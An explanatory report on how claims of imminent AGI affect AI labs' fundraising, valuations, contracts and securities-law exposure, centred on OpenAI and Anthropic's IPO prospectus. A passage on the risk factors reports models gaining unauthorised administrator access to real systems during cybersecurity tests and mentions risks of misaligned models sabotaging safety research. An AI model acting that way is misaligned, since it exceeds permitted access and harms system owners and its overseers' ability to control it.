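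The groups agree more about the direction of change. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, found that all five groups of forecasters it examined had moved their dates earlier in recent years. It concluded that AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion but that none of the forecasts was especially reliable. None of the medians in the table supports the claim that AGI is already here. But all of them predate the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and only the Metaculus figure is more recent than Astra, by one day.

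## How does a claim that AGI is near help a company raise money?

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion in revenue, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). In February 2026 the company announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). The deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money.

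OpenAI expects to need much more. In a July presentation, also obtained by the Financial Times, it projected spending about $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, notes that the company had put the figure at about $600 billion in February, though the two figures may not cover the same things. Over the five years, OpenAI expected to pay out $278 billion more than it took in, even with revenue rising from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 77% a year.

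Anthropic had raised about $141 billion by October 2026 and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Both draw on Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public. Other counts of the commitments are lower because they leave out some contracts. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives $542 billion to $567 billion, and separately mentions $125.2 billion of leases and up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity from SpaceX. If these amounts don't overlap, the total is between $788 billion and $813 billion. Some of the contracts run for as long as 20 years.

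Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, followed in November. The company priced 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that before fees, and selling shareholders received the rest. Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought a further $26.0 billion of shares at the same price, according to the company's closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). In all, Anthropic has raised about $259 billion.

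Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, raised $20 billion in January 2026, a month before SpaceX absorbed it. SpaceX went public in June, so its AI division can now draw on a parent company that also sells rocket launches and satellite internet. Anthropic, a rival AI developer, may also buy $120.5 billion of computing capacity on SpaceX's chips through 2029.

Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, but the company must still pay for much of its compute. A company in that position depends heavily on what investors believe about the next five years.

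### What a percentage point is worth

Suppose a lab's ordinary business, selling chatbots and coding tools, is worth $300 billion. If the lab builds AGI, it will be worth $10 trillion. Both numbers are invented. If *p* is the probability of AGI, the company's expected value in billions of dollars is:

V = (1 – p) × 300 + p × 10,000

Each percentage point of probability adds 1% of the difference between the two outcomes, or $97 billion. Persuading investors that the chance is 5% rather than 4% would therefore add an amount equal to nearly a third of the existing business's value.

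This treats AGI as if it would arrive immediately. Investors in risky companies want a high return for waiting. At 15% a year, $10 trillion in three years is worth 10 / 1.15³, or about $6.6 trillion, today, and the same amount in ten years is worth about $2.5 trillion today. The table shows what the company would be worth today, in billions of dollars, if the $300 billion already allows for the wait.

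| Chance of AGI | AGI immediately | AGI in 3 years | AGI in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 5% | 785 | 614 | 409 |
| 10% | 1,270 | 928 | 517 |
| 20% | 2,240 | 1,555 | 734 |

If the company wants a valuation of $1.25 trillion, an investor who thinks that if AGI comes, it will come in three years must believe it has a 15% chance. An investor who thinks it would take ten years must believe the chance is 44%. Persuading investors that AGI is near, and not just possible, therefore helps the company justify the valuation to those who think AGI is unlikely. It also reduces the stake that existing owners give up to raise money. With a 10% chance of AGI, they give up 2.1% of the company when selling $20 billion of new shares if investors expect it in three years, and 3.7% if investors expect it in ten.

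The chance of AGI needed to justify the price depends heavily on the value of the ordinary business. If that business were worth $1 trillion instead of $300 billion, the $1.25 trillion price would require only a 4.5% chance of AGI in three years. So the claim that AGI is near matters most to companies with little else to sell. The $10 trillion figure is also generous, because rivals might build AGI at about the same time and compete the profits away.

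### Claims that investors can't check

An investor can count a lab's customers but can't easily judge whether its researchers are three years from AGI or thirty. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry information, but that it becomes vaguer and less informative as the interests of speaker and listener diverge.

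Suppose ten of 100 labs are close to AGI, and all ten say so. If a lab loses nothing by making the claim and can raise money with it, perhaps 72 of the other 90 will make it too. An investor who hears the claim from one of these labs should then put the chance that it is true at 10 in 82, or 12%, barely above the 10% chance before any lab spoke. If the penalty for a false claim were large enough that only nine of the 90 made it, the chance would be 10 in 19, or 53%.

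The second case is a costly signal, an idea that Michael Spence developed in 1973 to explain why employers value degrees. A signal is informative when it is harder or riskier to send for those who lack the quality it is meant to show. A good score on a test run by outsiders is one example, and a contract that will ruin the company if it has misjudged demand might be another.

Anthropic's compute contracts are better evidence that it expects sales to grow than that it expects AGI soon. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts seven contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that, under an amended filing, the company owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver that capacity. Few executives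 would sign such contracts if they expected demand for AI to level off. But demand could grow enough to fill the data centres without anyone building AGI, and if demand falls short, shareholders will bear most of the loss.

Investments by suppliers are even harder to interpret, because a supplier can profit through extra sales even if the shares it buys do badly. It therefore needs less faith in AGI than a pension fund would. Amazon and Nvidia put up $80 billion of the $110 billion that OpenAI announced in February, and both sell it computing capacity or chips. The seven companies that bought Anthropic shares privately all supply chips, memory or cloud services to the AI industry. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of that class of share, which carries almost no voting rights, as mainly strategic business partners.

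Investors have the least to check when a startup has no product. Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, raised $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion in April 2025, when investors valued it at about $32 billion. It had announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then. The company had no revenue, so investors based almost the whole valuation on that promise and on Sutskever's record as a researcher.

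It is hard to tell how much a founder's reputation and the promise of AGI each contribute to fundraising. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025, at a $12 billion valuation and before releasing a product. She pitched AI that people could understand and adapt to their own needs, and said much less about superintelligence than Ilya Sutskever did at Safe Superintelligence. Yann LeCun's new company raised about $1 billion in March 2026 while he was saying publicly that large language models would not lead to human-level AI. A famous founder can evidently raise a great deal without promising AGI soon. Sutskever, after raising $3 billion, estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

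### Fear of missing out

A venture capital fund manager can think AGI is improbable and still invest, because these funds make most of their profit from a few investments. A fund that puts $10 million into a startup that fails loses $10 million. If it turns down a startup whose value grows a hundredfold, it misses almost $1 billion in profit, and its own investors will ask why a rival fund invested.

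*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) draws on earlier research to describe how hype creates the illusion of a rapidly closing window of opportunity, so that investors feel they must act quickly. A near date for AGI is effective at creating this urgency, because an investor who expects the technology in 2028 may have few funding rounds left to join, while one who expects it in 2045 can wait for the next round and see how things go.

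Emails provide direct evidence that fear influenced Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in July 2019. The month before, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed his chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Bill Gates under the subject line "Thoughts on OpenAI". Scott wrote that he had become "very, very worried" when he examined how far Microsoft was behind Google in training large models. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief to explain why he wanted the deal. The email became public in 2024 during the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott could have had this worry without believing that AGI was near, because it was about technology Google already had and how many years Microsoft would need to catch up.

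### Recruits and neighbours

Labs also compete for a small number of researchers, whom they pay partly in shares. In the invented valuation, a company with a 10% chance of immediate AGI is worth 62% more than one with a 5% chance. A candidate who believes the higher figure will value the same shares 62% more, so the lab can hire that person for less cash. Many researchers also want to work on what they consider the most important problem of their time.

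In November 2015, when OpenAI's founders were drafting the company's launch announcement, Elon Musk suggested in an email that they write it for the general public and link to a more technical version for recruiting. He saw "a lot of value" in having the public root for them. The email appears in *AI Generated Business*, a December 2024 report by the technology journalist Brian Merchant, who calls AGI a marketing and recruitment tool as well as a driver of investment. Job candidates are harder to fool than most investors, though, because many of them can assess the research. If a lab keeps attracting strong people who have worked at its competitors, that is some evidence that its claims have substance.

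Public support matters because data centres need land, power lines and permits. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments". Its example is Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, who dismissed concern about AI's effect on the climate on the grounds that people weren't organised to solve the problem anyway. By that reasoning, the quickest way to solve climate change is to build more data centres and let a future AI find the answer. AI Now also objects that the promise of AGI encourages governments to support American companies in a race with China and gives them an excuse not to regulate.

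National politicians may find this persuasive, but a county council deciding on a data centre has more immediate concerns. When OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate project in January 2025, they promised American leadership in AI and hundreds of thousands of jobs, and mentioned AGI only towards the end. A near date for AGI might even reduce local support, since people who expect AI to take their jobs have little reason to welcome a data centre.

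### Expectations that help to fulfil themselves

Investors who believe AGI is near give labs money, which the labs spend on chips. The labs use the chips to train better models, which seem to confirm that the investors were right. Chipmakers and power companies see the orders and expand, which makes the next round of growth easier. Belsunces Gonçalves, following the sociologist Harro van Lente, describes shared expectations of this kind as self-reinforcing because they guide both investment and development.

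OpenAI's early history is a partial example. At a public event in the spring of 2019, a journalist asked Sam Altman how the company would make money. He answered that it had never had revenue and had no idea how to get it. It had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system "to figure out a way to generate an investment return for you". The audience laughed, and Altman said he meant it. Merchant, who retells the exchange, sees no reason to doubt him. The money OpenAI raised on this basis paid for the research behind ChatGPT, which gave the company a business, although people rather than a generally intelligent system had to work out how to charge for it.

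Funding doesn't always produce the progress its backers expect. AI Now cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, a US programme of the 1980s that spent a billion dollars of public money seeking broad advances in AI and failed to reach its own goals. A loss of confidence can also reinforce itself. If investors become doubtful, labs buy fewer chips and their models improve more slowly, which makes the doubts look justified. A lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in fixed commitments has a particular reason to fear losing investors' confidence, whether or not its executives believe what they say about AGI.

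### The AGI clause

For several years, OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft gave the term AGI a direct financial value. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, it received rights only to OpenAI technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft would have no licence to anything from that point on. The founders wanted to prevent a commercial partner from controlling a technology that they thought should benefit everyone. The clause also gave the board the power to deny Microsoft extremely valuable technology by deciding that it counted as AGI.

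OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which was too loose a definition for a deal involving so much money. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had signed an agreement with a more precise definition in 2023. Under that agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI when it had built systems capable of generating the maximum profits its early investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

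A profit threshold of $100 billion makes little sense as a definition of intelligence, because a company could earn that much from advertising with a fairly stupid model, and a brilliant model might earn nothing if three competitors had equally good ones and cut their prices. The threshold does make sense in a contract, because it ensured that Microsoft got its return before it lost its rights. It also shows that OpenAI could use the word "AGI" very differently in private and in public. Less than two weeks after the report appeared, Altman published his statement that OpenAI was confident it could build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", which probably didn't refer to profits.

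In October 2025 the companies replaced this arrangement when OpenAI converted into a more conventional business. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032 even if they counted as AGI, so it had much less to lose from such a declaration. But OpenAI would still pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would lose access to confidential research methods at that point or in 2030, whichever came first.

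The revenue share was reportedly 20%, which would be $7.2 billion on OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue of $36 billion and $70 billion on its projected 2030 revenue. OpenAI therefore had a large incentive to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had the opposite incentive. The panel was there because neither could trust the other's opinion.

The companies removed the link in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030, up to a maximum, regardless of how its technology progresses. No payment depended on AGI when Greg Brockman told reporters, five months after the change, that he thought it had arrived.

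OpenAI never formally declared AGI while doing so could have benefited it. Altman suggested in December 2025 that AGI might already have "whooshed by", but OpenAI didn't ask a panel to confirm this. Perhaps it expected the panel to disagree, or thought a quarrel with its most important partner would do more harm than good. In either case, Altman's casual remark on a podcast committed OpenAI to much less than the same claim would have under the contract.

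### Do the critics show that hype brings in money?

Belsunces Gonçalves coined the term "deep hype" for promises of civilisational change set so far in the future that nobody can test them now. Unlike ordinary hype, which fades when a product disappoints, deep hype can keep attracting money for decades. The paper explains well why vagueness helps. A company that promises general intelligence can change the definition and carry on, whereas one that promises a particular drug fails visibly if the drug doesn't work.

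But the paper is a theoretical analysis of statements by industry leaders, and it doesn't measure how investors responded. Its idea of "deep hype" also fits promises that superintelligence will cure all diseases or settle the galaxy much better than it fits forecasts with dates near enough to check. Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's for AI-written code had such dates, and neither came true in time.

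AI Now argues that keeping AGI always on the horizon has a "market-preserving function" because it sustains investment in computing infrastructure. Its evidence is mainly statements by companies and their backers. It overstates its case when it writes that AI firms constantly assert that AGI is "months or weeks away", citing Altman's *Reflections* and a 2023 Microsoft paper on GPT-4. In his post, Altman predicted the first useful agents in 2025 but gave no date for AGI, and the Microsoft researchers described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of an AGI system.

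Merchant offers the best documentary evidence. His report shows OpenAI replacing phrases such as "digital intelligence" with AGI over several years, and Altman telling investors that AGI was the business plan. He also found that John McCarthy said in 1973 that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" while trying to get money for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth. This evidence establishes that people used these terms when asking for money, but not that they would have received less without them.

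In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "artificial intelligence" is mostly a marketing term, and that companies exaggerate what it can do to sell it and to justify replacing or degrading people's work. The book consists mostly of examples and interpretation, which are useful for understanding how salespeople talk but can't be used to separate the effect of the talk from the effect of the products.

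Better evidence that labels attract money comes from outside the AGI debate. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), by Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau, examined 95 companies that changed to internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. The companies' shares beat the market by about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, and companies that did little business online gained about as much as the others. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures reported that startups described as AI companies raised 15% to 50% more per funding round than other software startups. It found no evidence that AI was important to the product at about 40% of the 2,830 such companies it examined in Europe.

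The name-change study is the stronger of the two because it compares each company's price just before and just after the change. MMC's comparison could partly reflect quality, since startups that really use AI might deserve more money. Neither study is about AGI, and small companies in a stock market bubble are easier to overvalue than a lab whose backers can hire their own experts. A comparable test today would show investors two versions of the same pitch, one with a date for AGI and one without, but none of these critics ran one.

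### The case that talk matters little

The labs now have financial results that investors understand. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Early in 2025 it spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue, according to Parekh, and by the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents. It raised $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four-fifths of everything it had raised until then. Most of the investment therefore came after the sales, which is hard to explain if the promise of AGI was what attracted investors.

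Current sales don't fully explain the price investors pay, however. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that investors had valued it at $965 billion, about 20 times its revenue, which was running at a little over $47 billion a year. For a mature company, a profit of $40 billion a year would justify roughly that valuation. With a profit margin of 25%, Anthropic would need revenue of $160 billion a year to earn that much. Its revenue could grow to that level without AGI, so investors who disagree completely about AGI can pay the same price for the shares.

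Recent negotiations also suggest that large investors discount grand statements. Two months after Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, OpenAI raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having first sought $1.4 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). By early December it had extended the round, which was meant to bring in $20 billion. Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*, links the difficulty to the financial figures Anthropic had disclosed by then. Anthropic had its own setback in October, when slower revenue growth led some investors to discuss a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion instead of $2 trillion. Its revenue had grown by 45% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second.

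OpenAI's lower price was still 71% above the one it had agreed in February, so investors were still interested. They might have offered even less without the talk of AGI.

There is little sign so far that AI companies lose credibility or pay more for capital when they keep missing their predicted dates, though in theory they should. Musk's AI company raised $20 billion within weeks of his 2025 deadline passing. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, about eight months after the latest date Amodei had given for AI to write 90% of code. Investors may have forgiven these misses because the technology was improving quickly anyway, or they may never have taken the dates literally. If so, the dates probably didn't help the companies raise much money.

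## What do companies tell investors when the law holds them to it?

Buyers of newly listed shares can sue a company over false statements in its prospectus, so a claim there is riskier to make than the same claim on a podcast. In the United States, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers important untrue statements and omissions that made the document misleading. The company is liable even if the mistake was honest. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability only if they checked the statements carefully, so they have a strong reason to listen to their lawyers.

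The potential damages are large. If Anthropic's shares, which it sold at $83, were worth $50 when buyers sued, the buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $37 billion if buyers of all 1,127 million shares in the IPO qualified. Anthropic could reduce the damages by showing that something other than the false statement had caused part of the fall. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator, reviews a prospectus before the sale but doesn't vouch for it. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

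### How the law treats forecasts

In 1995 Congress gave listed companies special protection for "forward-looking statements". Investors can't win a private lawsuit over a forecast if the company identified it as one and gave specific reasons why it might fail, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The protection excludes IPOs and covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC. Anthropic therefore couldn't rely on it when it sold its first shares, and OpenAI, which is still private, can't rely on it now. Dario Amodei's predictions have had more legal protection since Anthropic's IPO.

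Companies without this protection can still defend a forecast as an opinion. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undercut it. A company could not safely write that it expects AGI in 2027 while hiding an internal forecast of 2035.

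Specific warnings can also protect a company from investors' lawsuits. In 1988 Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino sold $675 million of bonds with a prospectus stating a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. It didn't, and the bondholders sued. A federal appeals court rejected their case in 1993 because the prospectus had also explained in detail why the casino might fail, including that nobody had run one of that size.

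Courts also dismiss legal claims over "puffery", optimism so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In 2009 an appeals court ruled that JPMorgan's statement that it "set the standard for integrity" was puffery. Much of what executives say about AGI is at least as vague. A lawyer defending OpenAI could point out that Sam Altman himself has dismissed AGI as a marketing term.

Private fundraising has fewer rules, but the SEC's fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, still applies. It prohibits false or misleading statements in connection with any purchase or sale of shares, public or private. Investors who sue under the rule must prove that the speaker lied or was reckless, which is much harder than proving that a statement was wrong. Those who bought in a private round must also show that they relied on the statement.

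The treatment of "AGI by 2027" would therefore depend on the wording and the setting. This is how courts would probably approach some versions of it:

| Statement | Setting | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "The AGI era is close" | Anywhere | Puffery |
| "I think we'll have AGI by 2027" | Interview with the head of a private lab | Opinion; investors would have to prove that the speaker didn't believe it or recklessly misled them |
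| "We expect to build AGI by 2027", with a definition | IPO prospectus | Opinion, without the 1995 protection; the company must disclose serious contrary evidence |
| The same sentence, with specific warnings | Annual report of a listed company | Protected in private lawsuits |
| "Our model already does our engineers' work unaided" | Any pitch to investors | A claim of fact, and fraud if the speaker knows it is false |

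A company drafting a prospectus has little to gain from the third version. It could instead describe its current products and research, and let investors estimate for themselves when AGI will arrive.

### Cases about false AI claims

Most claims that have got companies into trouble resemble the last row of the table. In March 2024 the SEC announced its first cases of "AI washing", its term for false claims about the use of AI. Delphia, an investment adviser, had told clients that its AI used their personal data to predict which companies would do well, but it had no such system. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The two firms paid $400,000 between them.

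In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had misled investors about software that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the product removed the need for human order-takers, but people abroad were helping with most of the orders.

The next case involved private fundraising. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, whose shopping app supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any website. Saniger had raised more than $42 million. According to the prosecutors, the app's automation rate was effectively zero, and contractors in the Philippines were completing the purchases by hand. The SEC sued him on the same day.

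In 2024, Paul Roberts, founder of the advertising company Kubient, pleaded guilty to securities fraud in a case that arose from the company's IPO. Kubient had told investors it had successfully tested an AI tool for detecting advertising fraud, and had booked $1.3 million of revenue for the work, but the tests never took place.

In these cases, investigators could compare each claim with what the software did at the time, by counting the orders that people had handled or finding that a system didn't exist. None of the cases concerned a forecast of AGI. To bring a similar case over "AGI by 2027", investigators would have to settle what AGI means and then find evidence that the speaker privately expected something else.

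Two shareholder suits are closer comparisons, because they were about technology that was supposed to arrive soon. Tesla's investors sued over years of statements by Elon Musk and the company about self-driving cars. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the complaint, partly because many of the statements were about future plans. In June 2025 Apple's shareholders alleged that the company had misled them about how soon a more capable version of its assistant Siri would be ready. Apple had shown customers what it was going to sell, so the delay was much easier to identify than a delay in AGI would be.

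In February 2024 Musk sued OpenAI and asked a California court to find that GPT-4 was AGI, which would have put it outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew the suit four months later, before the court had decided the question. A ruling would not have changed the law on forecasts, because the dispute was about an existing model and a contract.

### What Anthropic warned investors about

Anthropic submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC on 1 June 2026. The SEC lets companies keep drafts confidential during its review, but they must publish the document at least 15 days before presenting the shares to investors. Anthropic (2026) announced the draft in a few sentences under Rule 135, which allows a company to mention a planned offering but not to promote it. Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October and began the investor presentations 15 days later.

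Risk factors, the section on what could go wrong, fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people "within our organization" share this concern. Before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* had drafted a similar mock risk factor, which offered no guarantee that the company's products wouldn't "precipitate the collapse of civilization".

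The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence of what the company believes. The IPO researcher Jay Ritter told CBS News that companies preparing to go public commonly list a large and varied set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Investors sue over risks that a company failed to mention, and hardly ever over risks that it exaggerated, so a cautious lawyer will include a risk that the executives consider remote.

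A prospectus also covers harm to shareholders, which is only part of the harm that AI could do. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to the public, and proposes a second kind of prospectus to cover those risks. The focus on shareholders affects how Anthropic worded its warnings. When it described models developing too fast for adequate safety measures, it listed the consequences as safety incidents, regulation, damage to its reputation and harm to "our business", according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

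Some passages are more informative because they report facts as well as possibilities. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more passwords and changed the system's settings. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. A false account of those events would expose the company to liability that a general remark about rogue AI would not.

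The warnings most relevant to AGI are about AI that does AI research. Anthropic told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could undermine that research or plant weaknesses in later models. Anthropic also warned that AI's contribution to its research could take progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

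The warnings that AI might disappoint investors were more commercial. Ortutay reports that Anthropic warned it might fail to secure enough compute to keep its models competitive. According to Mills, it also warned that it might overestimate demand and have to pay for equipment it doesn't need. The second risk grew during the offering, as Anthropic's compute and infrastructure commitments reached about $895 billion by early November.

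Both warnings are about Anthropic's position in the market. Neither is about the risk that AI progress in general may slow down, or that the abilities Anthropic expects may not arrive. Such a warning would be routine in a technology company's prospectus, so reporters writing about human extinction might well have passed over it.

### Is self-improving AI the business plan?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, drew a bolder conclusion from the prospectus. He thinks Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. He adds that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

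The risk factors support only part of this reading. They show that Anthropic already relies on its models for research and expects to rely on them more. But Anthropic presents this reliance as a danger to be managed, and a company can depend on a tool without staking its future on the tool improving itself.

The video that Anthropic showed to prospective investors provided better support for Mowshowitz two weeks after he wrote. In a transcript published by Willison (2026), the co-founder Tom Brown explains "compute multipliers", improvements that let the company train an equally good model with fewer chips. A fourfold multiplier cuts the compute needed from 100 units to 25. Multipliers compound, so a second fourfold improvement would cut it to about six. Brown said Anthropic believed this process could speed up "as we approach recursive self-improvement". He added that "Claude will be able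 to discover compute multipliers entirely by itself".

Brown was describing an advantage over competitors in a sales presentation, so self-improving AI was part of Anthropic's case for buying its shares, as well as something it warned investors about. Investors can sue over false statements in such presentations too, though the company has a defence if it took reasonable care. Brown still used "will" where a cautious lawyer would have preferred "may", but he gave no date, and most of his evidence was about the present. For example, he said that Anthropic's Mythos model had got Claude running on a new family of chips in three days, a job that used to take dozens of engineers months.

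Still, Brown did not go as far as calling it the core of the plan. He introduced compute multipliers as the second source of Anthropic's compute advantage, in a part of the video that also covered the company's ability to use four different families of chips.

Anthropic also changed what it told investors about the pace of progress while the offering was under way. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026), has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The company reaches the threshold when AI's help with research doubles the pace at which AI abilities improve. In an amended prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic wrote that "we may imminently meet" this definition (Rijo, 2026). Three days later, METR published its finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before (AP,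 2026).

In a second amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic now told investors that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". It had not observed the acceleration in its current models. The safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, stated that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the safety report is about a particular model and the amendment is about where the company expects its research to go.

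The law may help explain why Anthropic updated the wording so quickly. Courts have allowed shareholders to sue companies for describing a problem as a possibility after it had happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived part of a case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had kept referring investors to its general warnings about privacy after discovering a security flaw in its social network. Once Anthropic had decided internally that it had met the threshold, leaving "may imminently meet" in the document would have been legally risky.

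Of everything Anthropic told investors, the November determination is the best evidence that its leaders expect rapid progress, because they put it in a document that exposes them to lawsuits, and it invites scrutiny from regulators. But it is hard to interpret. The usual rule for reading a prospectus is to discount the warnings and trust the good news, and a statement that the company's AI is about to double the speed of research is both a warning to people worried about safety and an advertisement to people buying shares. Ortutay observes that AI's enormous risk and potential are, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point.

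The determination is still a forecast. Someone trying to prove it false would have to show that Anthropic hadn't really reached this view or had left out facts that undermined it, not just that progress slowed in 2027.

### What Amodei says elsewhere

Amodei has been more specific in public than his company was in the prospectus. The table compares three of his statements with the closest prospectus passages that Nolan and Ortutay quote.

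| Amodei in public | Anthropic in the prospectus | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023: a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Weaker: the same danger without a probability |
| September 2026: in six to 12 months' time, AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the internet | AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | Weaker: a similar danger without a date |
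| January 2026: "powerful AI" is possibly one to two years away, possibly much longer | No date in the quoted passages | No match |

This helps to reconcile two very different reactions to the document. Mills described the risk factors as the wildest in the history of IPOs, while Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic was playing down the danger and trying to sound like a normal company. Anthropic's warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with what its chief executive had been saying for three years.

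Amodei may still believe his own numbers. A lawyer would remove a 25% chance of catastrophe from a prospectus whether or not the chief executive was sincere, because a precise figure invites argument about how he arrived at it and adds little protection beyond the general warning. The missing date for powerful AI doesn't show what he believes either, because his lawyers would advise him to leave it out even if he privately expected it in 2028.

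Claims about AI's role in Anthropic's own research follow a different pattern. In May 2026 the co-founder Jack Clark said there was a more than 60% chance that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In June, days after the confidential filing, Clark and Marina Favaro wrote that Claude was producing more than 80% of the code the company adopted, and that its work was heading towards recursive self-improvement (Fortune, 2026). The prospectus gives a higher figure for code, more than 90% in September, and by its second amendment it included the determination about faster progress. The quoted passages from the prospectus don't include a date like Clark's, but they describe what was already happening at least as strongly as the public statements did.

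Anthropic evidently dropped the kind of claim that nobody could verify and kept what it could support with internal records. If its public statements about automated research had been mostly invented, its lawyers would probably have weakened them in what it told investors.

On 30 November, 11 days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Five weeks earlier, the company had warned investors that abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The company soon treated this problem as real, though readers could have taken the warning for boilerplate. Mowshowitz had understood from the prospectus that Anthropic would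 not slow frontier development on its own. The pause doesn't contradict that, because the company can keep developing models that it doesn't sell.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company, devoted 38 of the more than 250 pages in its prospectus to risk factors, by Ortutay's count. That is about 15%, compared with 28% for Anthropic. SpaceX also had to cover rockets and satellites, so AI probably received an even smaller share. The page count doesn't show how the company handled AGI or superintelligence, on which Musk had given investors many public forecasts.

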